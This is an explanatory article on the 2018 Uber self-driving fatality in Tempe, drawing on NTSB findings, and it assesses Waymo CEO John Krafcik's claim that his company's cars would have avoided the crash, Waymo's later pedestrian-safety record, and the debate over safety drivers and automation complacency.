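# Waymo's response to the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Tempe

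## How the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving technology struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Six days later John Krafcik, chief executive of Uber's rival Waymo, said he was confident that his company's technology could handle such a situation, the Los Angeles Times reported. Waymo was already carrying passengers in the same suburbs, some of them with nobody at the wheel.

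The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate or punish. Much of the report's evidence came from Uber, which gave investigators the car's logs and a playback of its sensor data. The investigators checked the car's speed and movements against recorders that Volvo had built into the vehicle, and the data matched. Uber's logs are the only record of how the software interpreted what lay ahead.

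### Two rivals in Arizona

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and by 2018 was a company under Google's parent, Alphabet. It first invited members of the public into its cars in April 2017, according to Waymo (2018), and at that stage an employee always sat at the wheel. In mid-October 2017 it began running cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, according to The Drive's *Waymo Is Already Running Self-Driving Cars With No One Behind the Wheel*. The driverless programme was still small five days before the crash, when *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018) reported that members of Waymo's rider programme in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, could now hail a minivan with no one at the wheel.

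Uber's test cars belonged to its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), a Pittsburgh-based division set up in 2015. In Tempe, Uber ATG kept 40 Volvos and employed 254 safety drivers, whom Uber called vehicle operators, to watch the road and take over when the system failed. It had given free rides during earlier testing but stopped in November 2017 to focus on development.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Uber had stolen its designs for self-driving sensors, and they settled on 9 February 2018, the fifth day of the trial. Waymo got about $244.8 million in Uber stock, a 0.34 percent stake at a valuation of $72 billion, according to Axios' *Stunner* (2018), along with a pledge that Uber would keep Waymo's trade secrets out of its technology. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018), Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, expressed regret over the affair but said Uber did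 not believe it had received any trade secrets. Krafcik commented on the crash six weeks after the settlement gave Waymo shares in Uber, its competitor.

### From sensor to steering wheel

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and controls that steers, accelerates and brakes a car without a human driver. It has to detect objects around the car, classify them, predict where they will go, and plan the car's movement accordingly. It then repeats the cycle with new sensor readings.

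Uber's car detected objects with eight radars, eleven cameras and one roof-mounted lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back, so it works in the dark. Uber's unit had a range of just over 100 metres, while the radars could reach 180 metres in a narrow beam. The software combined the readings to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

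Path prediction, the software's estimate of where a detected person or object would move next, combined the object's goal with its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's class. For instance, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane with the traffic. It gave no goal to an object in the "other" class, since it couldn't know where an unknown object was heading, and treated the object as stationary.

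The software began planning from a route that Uber had mapped in advance, in this case an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software adjusted speed or steering, usually gently, while separate rules governed hard braking.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of the loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached the site in the right-hand lane. The speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, pushing the bicycle at her side, at a place with no crosswalk. The logs give this sequence:

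| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
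| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

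The radar detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her tracking history. The software needed to compare her positions over time to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. After each change it had no earlier positions to compare, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

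When the system kept one label long enough to build up some tracking history, the goal it assigned to the labeled object was wrong. Vehicles and bicycles in the left lane usually travel along it, so the system predicted a path parallel to the car's. For about four seconds, its predictions alternated between a stationary object and one moving alongside the car, and neither prediction triggered braking.

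The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Investigators wrote in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same inquiry, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report's more exact analysis, the software could identify a pedestrian anywhere, but away from a crosswalk it would not assign that person the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from the person's observed speed and direction, provided that it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian from one reading to the next.

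At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed the object's label back to "other". The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned a path around it to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

The car's speed fell from 44 to 39 mph because it had begun slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, though the drop looks like a late reaction to Herzberg. The NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown the system planned in the final fifth of a second before impact had started before the safety driver touched the wheel. Turning the wheel switched off the automated driving system, which the industry calls a disengagement. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

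### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a change in deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, a process called action suppression, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the safety driver took control. It did not alert the driver when this second began.

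If the danger remained afterwards, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. On Mill Avenue, the permitted braking could no longer save Herzberg, so the system began the gradual slowdown, a fifth of a second before impact.

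Action suppression, the one-second delay before braking, probably did not determine whether the car hit her. Uber's software capped jerk, the rate at which deceleration could change, at 5 metres per second cubed. Braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency. If Uber had removed the delay but kept these limits, the car would still have hit her, though perhaps at a lower speed. The Volvo could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

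Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the system would detect a hazard that did not exist and make an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB did not connect those collisions with needless braking. The board accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

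The Volvo also came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. This version could detect pedestrians and bicyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo agreed on the reasons. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Volvo's simulations later suggested that the factory braking system would probably have prevented the collision.

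Early accounts did not distinguish Volvo's braking system from Uber's. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the driver. Fortune (2018) accordingly reported that the car's automatic braking "was disabled", which is true of Volvo's system. Uber's own system could brake in an emergency, under the restrictions just described, and it did sound an alert, but too late to help. The final report also revised the time of first detection from about 6 seconds before impact to 5.6, and the time when the system recognized the emergency from 1.3 seconds to 1.2.

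The NTSB did not report why Uber had the software discard tracking history. One plausible reason is that a new label might mean the sensors had picked up a different object, which would make the old positions misleading. The software's lack of a goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk is harder to excuse, because Uber ATG had prepared its safety drivers for that hazard. It trained them on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber's fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

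Most of these choices were survivable on their own. Poor path prediction is less dangerous in a car that is allowed to brake with full force at the last moment, and limits on braking matter less when a second system backs up the first. Uber had all these weaknesses at once and relied on an attentive safety driver to compensate for each of them.

### The NTSB's finding

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal cell phone throughout the trip. The board has no power to decide legal fault, so its finding of probable cause does not assign any.

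The board listed Uber ATG first among the contributing factors. It cited inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that rarely fails. It traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber ATG had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety. Company policy required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but this driver took neither.

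IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the failures of both car and driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". The formal finding places the emphasis differently, naming the driver first and the company second. The engineering record supports Sumwalt's emphasis at least as well, because Uber had made so much depend on one person's attention.

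The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet north. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city later replaced with rocks. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, but the NTSB said only that drug use had "possibly" affected her judgment. It could not establish whether she misjudged the car's approach or expected it to brake for her.

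The last factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had issued only voluntary guidance on automated driving systems. A 2015 executive order by Arizona's governor let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without submitting an application. A second order, dated 1 March 2018, required written certification only for cars that ran with no person inside. Companies had to certify that those cars met a few basic conditions, such as being able to reach a reasonably safe state after a failure. Uber's cars always had a safety driver, so Uber ATG filed nothing with the department before or during its testing in Tempe.

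## Krafcik's claim that Waymo's cars would have coped

Krafcik was speaking on 24 March 2018 at the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) convention in Las Vegas. He addressed the crash during a question-and-answer session, according to Fox Business' *CEO says Waymo dedicated to safe self-driving technology*. He shared the stage with NADA's president and the head of AutoNation, a chain of car dealerships. According to NADA, their topics included how dealerships could partner with Waymo.

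Jalopnik's *Waymo CEO* has the fullest wording of Krafcik's answer. He first qualified it as "based on our knowledge of what we've seen so far" and on how robustly Waymo had designed its own systems. He said that in the case of a pedestrian, or a pedestrian with a bicycle, Waymo had "a lot of confidence" that its technology "would be able to handle situations like that one".

Many readers saw a stronger claim. According to Jalopnik's headline, Waymo's technology would have avoided the crash, and another article was titled *Waymo chief says his tech would have averted fatal Uber crash* (2018). Sage, writing for Reuters, reported Krafcik as saying that the technology "would have safely handled" the situation the Uber car faced. Krafcik had expressed confidence about a type of situation. A system that copes with ninety-nine jaywalkers in a hundred can fairly be said to handle jaywalkers, even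 though it may hit the hundredth. Whether a Waymo car would have missed Herzberg on Mill Avenue that night depends on details that Krafcik didn't have.

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had taken the opposite view, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with either a human or a computer driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. There was evidence for her view. Herzberg wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she becomes visible in the car's forward-facing camera footage only about two seconds before impact.

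People with no stake in Waymo supported Krafcik's view. Raj Rajkumar, who led research on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told USA Today that the crash was exactly the type of scenario such cars are built to handle, in a remark carried by Transport Topics' *Waymo CEO Krafcik Has ‘A Lot of Confidence’*. Velodyne, which made the Uber car's lidar, was defending its own product. Its president told the Los Angeles Times that she was "baffled" and said the lidar could clearly image Herzberg and her bicycle in the dark but did not decide when to brake.

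The objection to Krafcik's statement was mainly about whether he could know it was true. Nobody outside Uber and the investigation had seen the car's logs, and the NTSB would not finish its work for another 20 months. In his reported remarks, Krafcik did not cite any test of a Waymo car in the Tempe scenario. Public confidence in Waymo's cars was also especially useful to the company at the time, because it competed directly with Uber, had kept its own cars on the road in Arizona, and planned to open a paid ride service there later that year.

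### Could a driver have stopped in time?

Tempe police tested the chief's opinion on the night of 22 March, under the same lighting as on the night of the crash and with NTSB investigators watching. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path. A second officer drove the Uber car towards the site and reported seeing the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet away. This was easier than spotting Herzberg on the night of the crash, because the second officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. The investigators separately checked the sight lines and found nothing that would have hidden Herzberg at any point in the last 5.6 seconds. They also found the road considerably brighter to the eye than it looks in the camera footage.

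The distances can be checked with some arithmetic, which is not the board's own calculation. At 44 mph a car covers 64.5 feet every second. Tempe police put the Volvo's average braking on that road at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. The distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, the car travels another 97 feet in that time, for a total stopping distance of 167 feet. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact when it came out of a long curve, so an attentive driver who first saw her there would have stopped with about 76 feet to spare.

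The same calculation shows why Moir's first view, which she based on misleading footage, seemed reasonable. If Herzberg had become visible only two seconds before impact, the car would have been 129 feet away. After the same reaction time, the driver would have had 32 feet left to brake and would have hit her at roughly 32 mph. Tempe police concluded in their own investigation, published in June 2018, that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

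The NTSB reached the same conclusion with more cautious numbers. It reasoned that drivers in a curve seldom scan beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. The board gave that driver 1.9 seconds to begin braking, and gave 3.5 seconds to one who saw her as early as the radar did. It summarised this as 2 to 4 seconds. The driver who noticed her at the start of the straight has 2.7 seconds by the arithmetic above. The board seems to have subtracted the time the car needs to stop, which it put at 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. But the time left before impact assumes a car that is hardly slowing, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A driver who braked at the board's deadline would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg. That margin is sensible because brakes take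 a moment to reach full force and few drivers press them as hard as they can.

### What the factory brakes might have done

Volvo's simulation of a much simpler system provides a stronger test of Krafcik's claim. It tested whether the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which was off that night, could have prevented the crash. Volvo's engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of the crash. The system recognised her as a hazard at 164 feet, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

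Volvo had an interest in this result, and in its simulation it made the generous assumptions that the sensors worked perfectly and the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The real system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at about that speed or slightly faster. In a test by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, which is encouraging but slower than the Uber car was travelling.

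A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, is therefore stronger evidence. Thatcham drove a Volvo of the same model and year, at the speed of the Tempe crash, towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. With real sensors and brakes, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB accordingly wrote only that the standard Volvo "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

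Uber also simulated the crash with its software as of September 2018, after engineers had changed how the system tracked objects and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had by then spent six months studying this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. It is better evidence about the old software, because it suggests that the information needed to save Herzberg was available in time and that Uber's earlier design failed to use it.

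All of this makes Krafcik's claim plausible but modest. If the emergency brakes on a family car might have been enough, a company that had worked on self-driving since 2009 was not promising much by saying its system could do as well. Krafcik could not have given this reason, because the tests became public only later. His claim mattered more for Waymo's driverless operation, because some of its cars in the same suburbs had nobody in the seat to catch their mistakes, as the person in Uber's car was supposed to do.

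### Waymo's evidence in 2018

In Las Vegas, Krafcik based his confidence on 5 million miles of driving on public roads, 5 billion miles in computer simulation and tens of thousands of physical tests. Waymo rehearsed dangerous situations, such as a car suddenly backing out of a driveway, at a private track in California before it used new software on the road. Waymo also told reporters that its long-range lidar could identify objects more than 300 yards away and show which way a pedestrian was facing.

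Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the failure came afterwards, in the software. The range of Waymo's lidar, nearly three times that of Uber's unit, therefore does not address what went wrong in Tempe. The staged tests were more relevant, but Krafcik did not say how many involved a person crossing a road at night away from a crosswalk, or how often the car failed, so their value as evidence is unclear.

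Five million miles is also a small sample for judging pedestrian safety. On the benchmark Waymo now uses for its safety data, human drivers in its cities would be expected to have 81 crashes that injure a pedestrian in 220.6 million miles, or about one every 2.7 million miles. That is roughly two in 5 million miles. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about a one-in-six chance of driving that far without injuring a pedestrian. Waymo's record is even weaker evidence of how safe its cars were on their own, because safety drivers were on hand to intervene for most of its early mileage.

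Journalists compared the two companies by how often a safety driver had to step in. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars went only about 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo's went thousands. 12News, a Phoenix television station, repeated the Uber figure. The gap probably reflects some difference in quality, but the two numbers measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much safer Waymo's cars were. Waymo's figure came from California, which required companies to report disengagements but left them considerable room to decide which ones counted. Uber's was an internal figure from Arizona, which had no such requirement. Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over, and a car on wide, familiar roads will go further without help than one in a busy city centre.

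The measure also doesn't capture the kind of failure that killed Herzberg. It counts the times somebody noticed a problem and acted. On Mill Avenue the safety driver took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before impact, which would have been recorded as one more disengagement.

### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo came closer to a direct test in 2021, when its researchers published a counterfactual simulation of 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a suburb south-east of Tempe where Waymo ran its service. They replaced vehicles in the reconstructed crashes with a simulated Waymo car. In 52 runs it replaced the vehicle that had initiated the crash, and it avoided every crash. In another 39 it replaced the vehicle that had to respond to somebody else's mistake, and it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made a further 10 percent less severe. In the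 remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome did not change.

The perfect score is less informative than the 82 percent. A car that never speeds, drinks or runs a red light will not start most of the crashes those behaviors cause, and a simulation is hardly needed to show this. The runs in which the Waymo car had to respond resemble Tempe, where a pedestrian crossed without right of way. The study did not include the Tempe crash, which fell outside both its period and its area. The researchers also worked for Waymo and tested later software than the version Krafcik was vouching for. Waymo (2023) nonetheless cited this reconstruction work, along with its mileage data, as evidence that its system reduces road deaths.

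### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo can now cite far more driving. In 2025 it publicised a journal study of 56.7 million driverless miles that found 92 percent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By March 2026 the total had reached 220.6 million miles, and Waymo's cars had been in 6 such crashes, 93 percent fewer than the 81 expected of human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo extended the count to the end of June, for a total of 270 million miles, and the reduction was still 93 percent.

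Waymo's own researchers produce these comparisons and have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. They count Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require it to file with NHTSA, and they list the crashes so that outsiders can repeat the count. For human drivers, they use police crash records and traffic volumes from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. They adjust the human crash rate upwards because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

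That last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, but the reduction is large even without it. Removing it lowers the expected number of pedestrian crashes from 81 to about 55, and 6 crashes would still be a reduction of 89 percent. Chance could also have affected a count as small as 6, but the reduction would plausibly be between about 84 and 97 percent, if the expected figure of 81 is taken as exact.

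Other limits are harder to quantify. The human benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, so it cannot show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot use the traffic data to adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways. California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 after trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

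Close calls don't appear in the figures either. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reported that a car in San Francisco stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a crosswalk. Her father said the car had nearly run her over, but Waymo said it would not have hit her.

A Waymo car with nobody inside hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a nine-year-old girl who got out of a car near her school and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

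Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. In a statement quoted by the blogger Donnelly, it added that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If both numbers are right, the human driver's impact would have had more than five times the energy. But the model is Waymo's own, and the comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph. A careful driver passing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed and does not assess the comparison.

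No Waymo car is known to have run down and killed a pedestrian as Uber's did. The closest case happened in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026. A man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, police said in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital.

According to Waymo's account in Alvarez (2026), *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, its car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man some 150 feet ahead, on the far side of the road, and began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. It had slowed to about 5 mph when a collision with an SUV threw him against the Waymo car's left rear side. Police said that nobody was at fault. If Waymo's figures are accurate, its car recognised a person in the road away from a crosswalk and allowed for the possibility that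 he would keep walking, which Uber's car had failed to do in Tempe. Waymo's published comparison does not include the death, because it covers five other metropolitan areas and stops at the end of June.

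## The dispute over safety drivers

Uber's design made Rafaela Vasquez, 44, who had worked as a safety driver since June 2017, the last safeguard against hitting Herzberg. Police and prosecutors mainly blamed her, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. Some of her former colleagues blamed Uber for how it staffed and supervised its cars. Others blame the job itself, because it demands a kind of attention that people cannot sustain. Waymo had held a similar view for years before the crash, but in 2018 it still employed safety drivers, one of whom reportedly fell asleep on a freeway.

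### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez looked. The NTSB analysed the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads and found that she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

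Hulu's records show that Vasquez's personal phone was streaming *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. Tempe police released this evidence in June 2018 in a 318-page report (Sperling, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu*, 2018). Vasquez told the NTSB that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet on which safety drivers logged the car's behaviour. But the tablet's data show that nobody had touched it for 19 minutes. She was not watching the road, but the phone was outside the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching the show rests on the streaming records and the direction of her gaze.

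Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could fire people for it. The timing of the stream also counts against Vasquez. It began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the tedium of that drive cannot explain it. Some other safety drivers blamed her outright. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for photographing a plane's contrail on the job, told Wired that her lapse was far worse than his (*‘I’m the Operator’*, 2022).

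### How Uber staffed its cars

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that the new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. It told Wired that cost was not a factor. That is hard to reconcile with wanting to run more cars, since the same staff could now cover twice as many.

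An Uber spokesman said after the crash that the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety. The NTSB disagreed. A second person could spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to do the job. Combining the two roles also gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road, because she now had to use the tablet herself.

Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's safety drivers, told Wired that solo drivers would typically test only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change. Meanwhile, managers were pressing drivers to "crush miles". Adam Caplinger, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers showed him video of himself still typing on the phone after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. He and Beltran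 both said they would not have picked up their phones with a colleague in the car.

Uber could catch this behaviour on cabin video, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage and usually did so only after somebody had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, the real number was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

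Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers complaining that some drivers seemed poorly trained and had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He urged Uber to put a second person back in each car. Five days is too short to prove that executives ignored him, but the email shows that someone inside the company saw the danger.

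Uber relied on the safety driver as its main safeguard in an emergency. A software feature called action suppression delayed braking, partly to give the driver time to act.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to putting two people in each car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Such a system would presumably have detected when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg.

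### Why a better system makes a worse supervisor

Automation complacency develops when safety drivers rarely need to intervene. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few minutes is constantly reminded that watching matters. As the software improves, hours pass without a mistake. The driver comes to trust the car, checks on it less often, and is less likely to notice when it does fail.

The NTSB cited decades of research on the effect. Davies and Parasuraman (1982) reported that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Later work found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are less complacent in simple tasks. The board had found complacency in the grounding of a passenger ship, and had blamed inattention and overreliance on automation for two earlier crashes of cars with driver-assistance features, in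 Florida and California. It concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

Uber's drivers described the same pattern to Wired, saying it was easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes. By March 2018, Vasquez had driven the Tempe route 73 times under computer control, including her last lap. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds.

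Staying alert was harder for Waymo's safety drivers than for Uber's because they had to intervene less often. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton, who had consulted for Waymo, compared Uber's reported 13 miles between interventions with the 80,000 miles that Google had once reported. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a driver covering 200 miles a shift would have to intervene about 15 times a shift in Uber's car and once every 400 shifts in Google's.

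Templeton proposed putting a second person in the car. A driver with a colleague beside them can rest their eyes for a moment while the colleague watches the road, and is unlikely to drift off completely.

Marc Green, a specialist in human factors, objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the person's mental state rather than to the circumstances. He considers Vasquez's loss of vigilance inevitable after 72 routine laps, and finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised this and still named her as the probable cause. There is a tension in the board's reasoning, because it called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer should plan for typical effects. But "inevitable" is too strong. The research predicts that a supervisor's attention will decline, which explains a wandering mind or a slow reaction better than it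 explains a television show that began before the drive.

### Who answered for the crash

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to prosecutors in another Arizona county. In March 2019, those prosecutors announced they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The case against Vasquez went back to the local office, which charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

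On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Her offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

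The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had by then named this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings the operators relied on were wrong. The operators shut off cooling pumps that should have stayed on, and the press blamed human error.

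Elish's definition concerns people who had limited control over the system, whereas Vasquez could see the road and could take over by touching the brake. The law journal article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds. It was less reasonable to expect her to stay attentive for hours beforehand. She had no control over that arrangement, because Uber decided that she would work alone, that nobody would check the video, and that the car would not warn her in time.

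Elish's idea fits the criminal case well. She wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone, and they later convicted only the person in the driver's seat. A technical programme manager had phoned the lead detective to warn of such an outcome. He said Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility", according to court documents that Wired described.

The idea fits the rest of the aftermath less well. Press attention did shift from Uber to Vasquez. MIT Technology Review reports that this happened within days, while Wired dates the main shift to June, when the Hulu records were released. But in Elish's account the technology appears faultless, whereas the NTSB detailed the failings of Uber's software and management. Uber also paid settlements to Herzberg's family. Vasquez was partly at fault, though she bore more than her share of the legal blame.

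### Waymo's case against human supervision

Google's view of human supervision came from an experiment in 2013, when it let employees try a system it was developing. The system would drive itself on highways and ask the person at the wheel to take over in difficult situations. Cameras recorded employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph, Dave reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

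Krafcik, who joined two years after the tests, called the results "pretty scary" and said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". He said the company decided within a couple of days of the napping incident to work only on cars that would never need a person to take over.

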